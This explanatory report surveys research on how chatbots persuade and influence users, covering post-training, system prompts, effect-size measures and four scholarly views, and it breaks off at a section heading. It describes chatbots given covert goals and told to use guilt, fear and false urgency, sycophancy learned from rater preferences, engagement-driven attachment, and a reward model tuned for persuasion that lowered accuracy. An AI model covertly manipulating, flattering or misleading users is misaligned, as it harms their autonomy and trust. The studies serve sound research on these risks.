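# How AI chatbots influence user behaviour and trust in personalised products

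## How personalised chatbots work and how their influence is measured

An AI chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most widely used. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude are similar, while companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai give the user a character to talk to. People use these products for help with writing and facts, and for advice about health, money and relationships. Many are personalised, meaning that their answers and offers change according to data about the user, such as occupation, earlier conversations or past purchases.

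Online shops have personalised the items they show visitors since the 1990s. Chatbots add conversation, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons to think that this changes the risk. A chatbot can adjust its approach in response to each reply, long exchanges allow it to influence users in steps too small to notice, and nobody reviews the vast majority of conversations.

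Researchers have since studied whether such products change what people think and do, whether designing them to hold attention alters behaviour, and how users come to trust them. They disagree most about how large the effects are. Some of that disagreement is about how people and chatbots behave, but some arises because teams measured different things or reported much the same thing in different units.

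### How many people use chatbots, and for what

OpenAI said at its developer day in September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. In the United States, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 24% used them every day. The most common purpose was searching for information, at 42% of all adults. A fifth had sought medical advice, 10% emotional support or advice, and 4% companionship.

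These figures vary considerably with the wording of the question. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University, found that 27% of American internet users have "significant emotional or social interactions" with chatbots. This includes people who confide in a chatbot, ask it about important life issues or rehearse difficult conversations with it, so it is much broader than Pew's definition of companionship. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* adds that 31% of this group, or roughly 8% of adults online, consider AI a friend. On health, the research organisation KFF found that 29% of Americans use AI at least monthly for information and advice, up from 17% in 2024, according to Good Morning America.

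Chatbots' influence on shopping is the hardest to measure. Bennett (2026), in *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots*, cited a National Retail Federation finding that 49% of consumers planned to use AI for their holiday purchases. Ten days earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, had reported a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans had no such plan. Both surveys measured intentions, not purchases.

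The share of people who use a chatbot for a purpose also differs from the share of conversations about it. A tenth of adults can have sought emotional support from a chatbot even though such conversations are a small part of its use. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, practical guidance made up 28.3% of conversations, writing 28.1% and information-seeking 21.3%, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflections, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

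### How a chatbot product is put together

A chatbot is built on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. To generate text, the software picks a likely next piece, adds it to the end and repeats. A model trained only in this way will continue almost any document, so it may respond to a question with a list of further questions, since such lists are common on the internet.

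Post-training, the further training that turns the raw model into a chatbot with particular behaviour, deals with this. The developer first trains the model on examples of good conversations. Then come human ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and after many thousands of such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the usual formula converts the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers the first answer:

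P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. The ratings may come from paid workers or from users pressing a thumbs-up button. Raters tend to like answers that are true and useful, but they also like to hear that they are right, so the chatbot can learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

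The company that runs the finished product, often called the operator, then adds a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's first message and usually hidden from the user. It can set a name, a tone, a list of forbidden subjects or a goal. A few paragraphs of text can turn the same model into a bank's helpdesk, a flirtatious companion or an advocate for one side of a policy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used system prompts to give the company's Gemini 3 Pro model covert goals without retraining it, such as moving a user's money towards the riskier of two investment funds.

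Memory works in a similar way. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the product saves notes about the user and adds the relevant ones to the text the model receives. ChatGPT and Claude both store such notes and let users enter their occupation, interests or values, as Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) describe in *Personalized to Persuade*. If a note records that the user is a nurse with two children, the chatbot may answer a question about flood defences with an explanation based on hospital triage. Yazan and colleagues call this contextualisation, which means framing a message in a setting that is meaningful to the reader.

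Some products also carry advertising. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes a system that matches advertisements to the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, to the person's wider use of ChatGPT. Advertisers can upload product feeds, which are structured lists of their goods. In most campaigns, they either pay for each click or let the system bid for a chosen outcome, such as a sale. OpenAI says that the advertisements are labelled and separate from the answers, and that advertisers do not influence the answers and cannot see private conversations. The advertising business reached annualised revenue of $1 billion in under 200 days.

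### How recommender systems rank, and how chatbots use them

A recommender system is software that ranks items such as posts, videos or products for each user. It first narrows a catalogue of perhaps millions of items to a few hundred candidates. It then ranks the candidates, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each one based on what that user and similar users did before, and shows the top of the list.

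How a system ranks content depends on which user response the company chooses to predict. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of clicking on video A and would then watch for two minutes, and a 10% chance of clicking on video B but would then watch for twelve. A ranks first if the system ranks by clicks, but B ranks first if it ranks by expected viewing time, which is 1.2 minutes for B and 0.6 for A. The ranking reflects whether the user will be glad afterwards only if the company also measures that and gives it weight.

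A chatbot that makes recommendations combines a recommender with a language model. When a user asks for a quiet hotel in Lisbon for under €150, the software turns the request into a catalogue search, the recommender ranks the matches, and the language model receives the best few and writes the reply. The operator can influence both which hotels are selected and how they are described. For example, it could favour one chain through the system prompt without biasing the ranking, or through the ranking without making any description inaccurate. Experiments on purchases therefore have to separate the two effects. Many chatbots have no catalogue and draw their suggestions from their training text or a web search.

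### Persuasion, manipulation, trust, reliance and engagement

Persuasion here means changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Unlike coercion, it is something the person can in principle resist. It also differs from nudging, which is behavioural economists' term for changing how options are laid out. For example, putting a hotel at the top of a list gives it an advantage without any argument in its favour.

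Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons. In their example, a fitness coach persuades rationally by citing the proven health benefits of exercise, but manipulates by shaming a client's body. Real coaches often do both in one session. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, which shaming may not require.

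Measuring whether users changed their minds doesn't show how the chatbot influenced them, so Akbulut and colleagues measured its use of manipulation separately. They listed eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency, and used a second language model to check the chatbot's replies for them. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the system prompt instructed the model to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when the prompt gave it the same covert goal but no instruction to manipulate.

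Trust is a user's belief that the system is competent and acts in the user's interest. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whether or not the user reports trusting it. For example, a driver who is late may follow a navigation app down an unfamiliar lane despite thinking it is probably wrong. Similarly, Yazan and colleagues found that, among 407 participants, those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly relied more on the assistant but trusted its competence less. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. A lawyer with calibrated trust might accept a chatbot's spelling corrections at a glance but look up every case it cites.

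Reliance and persuasion can also occur separately. Someone with no opinion about hotels who books the first one a chatbot suggests has relied on it, but had hardly any attitude to change. Someone else may be convinced by a conversation that exercise is valuable and still not exercise. Yazan and colleagues gave participants an expert assessment of an invented flood-barrier project, then a chat with an assistant that supplied arguments against the experts. The researchers counted a shift in confidence in the experts as persuasion and a reversed decision on the project's budget as reliance.

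Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by clicks, session length, messages sent and return visits. Engagement optimisation means training or designing a product to raise those numbers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives two typical measures. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct kinds of task. Such increases could mean that people find the tool more useful as they learn it, or equally that they have formed a habit they would rather not have. High engagement also need not involve persuasion, since a person can play word games with a chatbot for two hours a night without changing any opinions.

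Attachment is an emotional bond with the system, which researchers measure, for example, by users' distress at the thought of losing it. It is distinct from heavy use, so a programmer who sends two hundred messages a day may switch to a rival product without regret, while someone who writes to a companion app only on Sundays may dread its closure.

### How an experiment isolates an effect

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of companion apps are lonelier than other people. The apps may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought out the apps. A randomised experiment removes this ambiguity by using chance to decide which treatment each participant gets. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, temperament, loneliness and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce,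 the treatment caused the difference.

An experiment may vary only a narrow aspect of the chatbot. In one that McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 477 people received incorrect health information from chatbots that differed in how conversational they were, then rated the chatbot's credibility.

Akbulut and colleagues used this kind of design on a much larger scale, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of the participants chatted with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another third chatted with a model that had the same goal but not those instructions. The remaining third were the control group, who turned over information cards instead of chatting, to show what would have happened without the chatbot.

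Those cards leaned towards one side as well. The comparison therefore shows how much a slanted conversation adds to slanted reading, and the difference would probably have been larger against a control group that read nothing. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, all four groups talked to an assistant, and only its tone and tailoring varied. That design can show what warmth or tailoring adds, but it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of talking to an assistant at all. Two studies can report very different "effects of AI" simply because they used different comparison groups.

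Researchers can measure influence by asking participants to rate their attitude on a scale, here from 0 to 100, before and after the treatment. One way to summarise the results is the average change in points, but Akbulut and colleagues used two other measures. They counted participants who began at the neutral midpoint of 50, or on the side the model was promoting, as "strengthened" if they moved further in that direction, for example from 60 to 90. They counted participants who began on the opposite side as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. A move from 45 to 55 therefore counts as a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 does not, even though it is four times as large.

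A behavioural outcome is something a participant did, such as signing, paying or choosing, rather than an opinion they reported. After the policy conversations, participants could say whether they would sign a petition. They could also donate some or all of a bonus, worth $3 in the United States, to a civic organisation. The organisation was invented, as participants learned at the end, but when they chose, they believed that the money was real and theirs. In the finance study, they could stake a further bonus on the portfolio they had just put together, and in the health study, they could trade bonus money for a trial of a food supplement. The sums are small, but deciding what to do with them still requires more of a participant than moving a slider to give an opinion.

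### How one result can sound small or large

In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 people choose between two phone plans after reading a leaflet, and another 1,000 choose after talking to a chatbot that favours plan B. In the leaflet group, 20% pick plan B, compared with 30% in the chatbot group.

The difference is 10 percentage points (pp). Dividing 30 by 20 shows that the chatbot group chose plan B at 1.5 times the leaflet group's rate, or 50% more often. The third common measure is the odds ratio. Odds are the share who did something divided by the share who did not, so the leaflet group's odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and the chatbot group's are 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43. The odds ratio is the chatbot group's odds divided by the leaflet group's, or about 1.71.

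All of these figures are correct. A company selling the chatbot to phone networks would advertise a 50% increase in sales of plan B. A sceptic would point out that, on balance, the chatbot made no difference to nine people in ten. Reading the odds ratio of 1.71 as "71% more likely" is a common mistake that overstates the 50% increase by almost half.

Odds ratios suit statistical models well, and Akbulut and colleagues report their main results in this form. On its own, though, an odds ratio gives no idea of how many people changed course. For that one needs the starting rate, as the same ratio of 1.71 shows at four different starting points:

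| Share choosing plan B without the chatbot | Share with the chatbot | Difference | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% | 1.4 pp | 1.69 |
| 20% | 30% | 10 pp | 1.50 |
| 50% | 63.2% | 13.2 pp | 1.26 |
| 80% | 87.3% | 7.3 pp | 1.09 |

A 5-point shift on a 0–100 attitude scale is hard to judge without knowing how widely people's scores vary. Researchers often divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of that spread. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the standardised effect is 0.2, which by convention counts as small. If nearly everyone scored between 45 and 55, the same shift would be a very large effect.

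In a product with 1.2 billion users, an effect of one percentage point would amount to 12 million people if everyone met the same persuasive message and responded as the study participants did. No experiment has established that for a product of this size. The number of users explains why one writer can call a one-point effect negligible and another can call it alarming, even when both have read the data correctly.

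Chance also affects the measured difference. With 1,000 people in each group, the 10 pp difference has a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) of roughly 6 to 14 pp. With only 100 people in each group, the same difference has an interval of about −2 to 22 pp. Because that interval includes zero, the smaller experiment could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect.

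## Four views of how much chatbots influence their users

Researchers hold four main views of how much chatbots influence their users. Some think conversation with AI is a powerful new means of persuasion. Sceptics think the effects are modest in practice, because few people will sit through a persuasive conversation unless somebody pays them to. Others think single conversations are the wrong thing to measure, since influence builds up through repeated use of products designed to hold attention. Finally, some think most of the influence is help that users want.

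Many researchers hold more than one of these views. Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics co-wrote several of the experimental studies that show how persuasive chatbots can be, but he doubts they will sway many voters. Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford co-wrote one of those studies and also led a study of how people become attached to chatbots over a month of use.

### Conversation with AI is a powerful new means of persuasion

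Kobi Hackenburg, who works at Oxford and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has made this case with Tappin, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and others. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, he says scholars have long known that conversation is one of the most persuasive forms of communication. A canvasser can find out which objection matters to the person at the door and answer it, whereas a leaflet's writer has to guess. Yet most research on persuasion dealt with advertisements, leaflets and broadcasts, and its methods were poorly suited to dialogue.

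Talking to large numbers of voters used to be expensive because campaigns needed people to hold the conversations. Chatbots remove that need, and even sceptics accept that they save money. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which may be why the saving is only between a quarter and a half.

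Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI changed people's views on policy more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against it. It also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers. The researchers trace the advantage in debate to speed. A model can write several paragraphs in a second, so it can offer dozens of factual claims in 15 minutes. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters they had coached.

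The researchers don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell them apart.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that text conversation is already a normal channel for persuasion. Political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, parties in countries such as India and Brazil use WhatsApp heavily, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Some campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to converse with voters. Francesco Salvi and colleagues have extended the case from politics to shopping, where the customer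 usually starts the conversation.

If all this is right, it matters who controls the AI. Wealthy companies, campaigns and governments could use it to replace the professionals they now employ, extending their existing advantage. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a large one. But even if every campaign could buy the same model, the company that makes it would decide which positions it can be used to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think that power might pass to the companies that supply the models.

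In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Tadepalli (2026) quotes this prediction in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and accepts that the experiments support it, but thinks they provide little evidence about elections.

### The effects are modest in practice

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, agrees that chatbots can persuade. "Persuasiveness is actually the 'easy' part," Simon writes. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and shifting their view after that is harder.

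Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. An experiment that pays people to discuss a policy with a chatbot guarantees the first step, so it measures only the second. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the first step is the larger obstacle, because people are busy and most are not very interested in politics. In most studies the conversation lasts five to ten minutes, whereas an advertisement takes 15 or 30 seconds. If a thousand people watched an advertisement but only twenty would agree to the conversation, the chatbot would have to be fifty times as persuasive per person to have the same total effect.

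People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot are probably among the hardest to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that they tend to be the most politically engaged and have the most settled opinions. In their field experiment, a chatbot that covertly argued for one side of a policy during ordinary use had far less effect than one open conversation about the policy. In many cases, the subject never came up during ordinary use.

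Simon and the misinformation researcher Sacha Altay give further reasons to expect resistance in *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections. People often form a party loyalty early in life and judge new information in light of it. They usually adjust their beliefs only slightly towards what they hear, and they give their own intuitions more weight than what other people tell them. They also tend to think others are more gullible than they are, which may help explain why so many people expect AI propaganda to work.

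Evidence from earlier campaigns supports this. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Commercial advertising has a slightly larger effect. Simon and Altay cite a review of several hundred estimates, which found that a company that spent 1% more on advertising typically sold about 0.1% more. None of this evidence concerns conversation, so it cannot rule out that chatbots are different. But it does show that mass persuasion has had little effect despite a great deal of money and skill, so anyone who predicts a large effect from a new technology needs to explain why the old obstacles will disappear.

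In elections, opposing campaigns can use the same tools, so if both sides send equally capable chatbots to the same voters, much of the effect may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues consider such contests too, but they worry more about the power a chatbot supplier would have over both sides. The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted their participants again some months later, most but not all of the change in opinion had gone.

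Velez and colleagues add that a company trying to influence its users secretly faces a dilemma. A passing remark is hard to notice but has little effect, while a forceful argument works better but is visible to outside auditors and to users, who may leave. In their experiment, even the mild version made participants somewhat less willing to recommend the chatbot or continue with it. But participants did not use the chatbot less during the experiment or trust it less, so the harm to the company might be smaller than these answers suggest.

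In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan and colleagues similarly conclude that fears about persuasion "are likely to outstrip reality" and that AI will mostly reinforce what people already read and do. They are more concerned that it will make monitoring and propaganda cheaper for groups with few resources, and that governments that control AI development will build their preferred narratives into the models. Tadepalli argues that every campaign and intelligence agency has been able to buy AI that persuades better than any human, so the effects should be visible by now, but finds no sign of them in the 2026 American midterm elections.

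The sceptics' argument is strongest for mass political persuasion, which nearly all of them write about. It is weaker when the user starts the conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot which mattress to buy is already giving it the attention that a political campaign struggles to get, and may have no brand loyalty. Tadepalli explicitly sets this kind of case aside, giving the example of an AI that runs a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

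### Influence builds up through repeated use

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute defines influence more broadly, as any case in which an AI system convinces people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Because this definition includes feelings, a companion app that leaves its user dreading the end of each conversation has influenced that person, even if it has never argued for anything.

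Gausen divides the abilities involved into deception, persuasion and what she calls relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking replies encourage the user to treat the system as a social partner, for example by mirroring the user's emotions. A chatbot might combine these abilities, using rapport or personal details from earlier conversations to make a later argument more effective. An experiment in which each participant talks to a chatbot only once would not detect this.

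Gausen also thinks influence accumulates over time. Velez and colleagues explain why one might expect this, though they went on to find little sign of it. People in a typical experiment have a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas real users return to the same product for months. In that time the chatbot may remember earlier conversations and adapt to them, and users may trust it more as it becomes familiar.

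The most distinctive claim in this case is that people can want more of something while enjoying it less. Psychologists distinguish wanting, the urge to have or do something, from liking, the pleasure it gives. Someone who checks a news feed for the twentieth time in an evening may feel a strong urge to look but get almost no pleasure from it. Gausen reports that participants in Kirk's study sought more AI companionship from chatbots even as they enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood at the time but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. If this pattern is common, neither heavy use nor a pleasant first week shows that a product is good for its users.

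Current training methods may make the problem worse. During post-training, a rater comparing two replies to a lonely user can judge which is warmer or more helpful now, but can't know which would leave that user better off in six months. Gausen is concerned that developers who optimise for such short-term preferences may select features that seem beneficial at first but harm people later, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

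Some companies also have a commercial reason to encourage it, because longer use can bring in more subscription or advertising revenue. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, a point at which the company's interest and the user's can differ. Jacob Teeny, a marketing researcher at Northwestern University, relates chatbots' influence to shopping in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*. He compares a chatbot to "a tireless therapist" that reaffirms a person's interests and beliefs. People who feel understood come to trust the chatbot, and some may then follow its recommendations without questioning them.

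In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay reply to the argument from repetition. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before (the illusory truth effect). But the effect depends on who makes the claim. Repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less, and the effect disappears when people distrust the source. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

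These examples are a problem for the view that repetition is enough to change people's minds. They are less of a problem for Gausen's view, because people choose their chatbots and may trust them, whereas few people choose political advertisements. Velez and colleagues came closer to a fair test, since their participants used the same chatbot for weeks and trusted it moderately. Its effect on their opinions did not clearly grow over that time. But the chatbot raised the policy only occasionally, and nobody had tuned it for engagement or companionship. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that covert political persuasion builds up gradually, but it leaves open whether attachment does.

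### Most of the influence is help that users want

If a chatbot's advice is sound, a large effect on behaviour is a sign that the product works, because people usually use a chatbot when they want something from it. Most conversations with ChatGPT involve practical guidance, writing or information-seeking. When someone asks whether to repair or replace an old boiler and replaces it because of the answer, the chatbot has influenced their decision, which was the purpose of asking.

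Tom Stafford, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sheffield, welcomes the finding that language models persuade best with facts and evidence. In *Language models are persuasive*, he also describes how this could go wrong. Rival political groups might compete to find facts that suit them, invent them when they can't find any, and try to corrupt the institutions that supply facts to the models, until facts lose their value. Stafford thinks that some of this already happens without AI, and that it will not make facts worthless.

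Several researchers whose main concern is different accept part of this case. Simon notes that chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories and might help others stop smoking, and regards persuasion as legitimate when it gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Hackenburg and colleagues think that persuasive chatbots that supply so much information could leave citizens better informed, provided the information is accurate and people can absorb it. Tappin adds that if a chatbot used accurate evidence and reasonable arguments to lead voters to switch parties, it would not obviously have harmed them.

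Tappin's main contribution is to ask what chatbots replace. Medical researchers usually test a new drug against the existing treatment, because that is what patients would otherwise receive, and a drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than the old one. Chatbots should also be compared with what people would otherwise use. In one experiment, talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube did, but about as much as talking to an anonymous stranger online. A chatbot may inform people better than no research, about as well as a web search, and sometimes worse than a document written by experts.

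Tappin applies this to a prominent study in *Science* which concluded that sycophancy is harmful. Participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a critical one, and those given the sycophantic one became surer that they were right. In one of the experiments, however, the researchers had told the critical chatbot to regard the user's conduct as morally unacceptable. Without a chatbot, few people would have turned to an adviser like that, and most would presumably have talked to a spouse or friend, who might well have taken their side too. The study shows that a chatbot's manner matters, but it didn't test whether people would be better off without chatbots.

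The choice of comparison also has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines define "otherwise". It could mean without AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with whatever the person would have read or heard elsewhere.

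Companies describe their products as helping users. OpenAI presents its advertising as a way to expand access to ChatGPT, and says that advertisers do not influence the answers. That claim matters because advice is worth less to the user if somebody else has paid for it. Teeny describes a product search in which AI selects a few options out of hundreds and uses its most convincing tactics to promote a sponsored one. The customer would feel helped and might be satisfied, without knowing that the AI had left a better product off the list.

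The most serious problem for this view is the finding that inaccurate claims persuade people about as well as accurate ones. If people can't tell the two apart, they can't pick out good advice just by following what convinces them. Whether the chatbot's influence is helpful then depends on its developers and whoever writes its instructions. In experiments, chatbots have led people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them.

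### Which of these views can be true together

Chatbots can be very persuasive in conversation and still have little effect on a population, because the total effect also depends on how many people have such conversations. Tappin's two positions are therefore consistent. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, also holds both, judging that AI probably does not yet outperform professionals outside the lab. Hackenburg and colleagues also concede that the number of people reached may matter more than how persuasive the chatbots are. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the future. If people start to consult chatbots about how to vote as readily as they now consult them about recipes, the obstacle that Simon describes will shrink.

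Gausen and the sceptics disagree more directly, since she expects influence to accumulate and they expect it to fade or remain small, but they have mostly studied different outcomes. A man might talk to a companion app every night for a year, become miserable whenever it is unavailable, and vote exactly as he always has. His case would support Gausen on attachment and Simon on politics. Their views would conflict if they disagreed about whether the same outcome, in the same kind of product, grows with continued use.

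The view that chatbots mostly help people is more about whether their influence is good than how large it is, so it fits with either large or small effects. It fits less well with Gausen's account of wanting and liking. People who defend a product as helpful often point out that its users keep coming back, which is reasonable evidence for most products but poor evidence if people can return more and more often to something they enjoy less and less. To find out whether a product helps, researchers have to measure how its users are doing over time and compare them with similar people who did not use it.

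### The factual questions that divide them

The first question is whether people who change their opinions also change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained real donations, but they cite earlier work in which chatbots' effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated, and information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action. So the best method for changing opinions might not be the best for changing behaviour.

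Researchers also disagree about personalisation. Simon reports that in the largest persuasion experiments, tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference, while the volume of facts mattered far more. This weakens the case for fearing precisely targeted propaganda. But Gausen's argument depends on a chatbot remembering what a person has confided over a long period, such as a year, which is different from knowing their age and party.

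Purchases may be easier to influence than votes. The customer often has no firm preference, has asked for advice and can buy immediately. A chatbot can also determine which products the customer sees. The weak effects of ordinary advertising may therefore be a poor guide to how much a shopping assistant can influence customers. Shoppers who suspect a sales pitch may still resist it, as they resist other sales pitches.

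The dispute about attention is over whether a product designed to hold it only lengthens conversations that users were enjoying anyway, or keeps them talking after they had decided to stop. Only the second effect would support De Freitas's concern about manipulation. Attachment to a chatbot may comfort one user but keep another from seeing friends. Researchers also have to compare this attachment with what those users would otherwise have had.

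Trust affects nearly all of these questions. Simon and Altay point out that people can change their beliefs quickly when they trust the source. When journalists reported the death of Queen Elizabeth II, for example, people believed it at once. If users come to trust chatbots in the same way, they may be much easier to persuade than past political campaigns suggest. Whether that is good depends on how closely their trust matches the chatbot's accuracy and on whose interests the chatbot serves.

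The last question is how much these effects matter at scale. Large effects in paid experiments may shrink in ordinary use, where the subject seldom comes up and people can close the window. But even a small effect may matter in a product with over a billion users, and Velez and colleagues grant that the slight shift they found could matter in a close election. Researchers need to know how often influential conversations occur, how long the effects last, and how many of the people affected would have changed their minds anyway.

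## Do conversations that change opinions also change actions?

Experiments on persuasion by chatbots measure opinions much more often than actions, and the evidence on opinions explains a good deal about how chatbots persuade. But campaigns want votes and charities want money, so the results matter most if people whose opinions change also act differently.

### How far one conversation moves an opinion

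Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported the largest set of these experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In total, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the AI moved opinions towards the side it was arguing for by 9.4 points, averaged across the versions tested. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still receive their full fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

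Some participants read a 200-word message written by an AI model instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 percentage points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinions by about 7 points, so most of the effect did not depend on conversation. The rest may not all come from the back-and-forth, because nine minutes of chat can hold far more argument than 200 words. A US study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

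A month later, the researchers in the UK study contacted people who had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training could matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

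The researchers also did their own post-training. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made two open models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive. The smaller of them, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models, which had already been through extensive post-training, gained only 0.6 points. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect.

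A group with little money could make a free model fairly persuasive, without the restrictions a large company might place on its own product.

### Why facts persuade, and what happens to their accuracy

The researchers gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, or 27% more. Some well-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal stories.

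Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in the conversations. Each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation across all the conditions they tested. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise.

The researchers checked the claims with a language model that could search the web, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% compared with 70% in one experiment, and 72% compared with 82% in another.

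The false claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than accurate ones, even though an invented statistic can fit an argument perfectly. When the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors were probably a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

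The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Candidates and campaign advertisements

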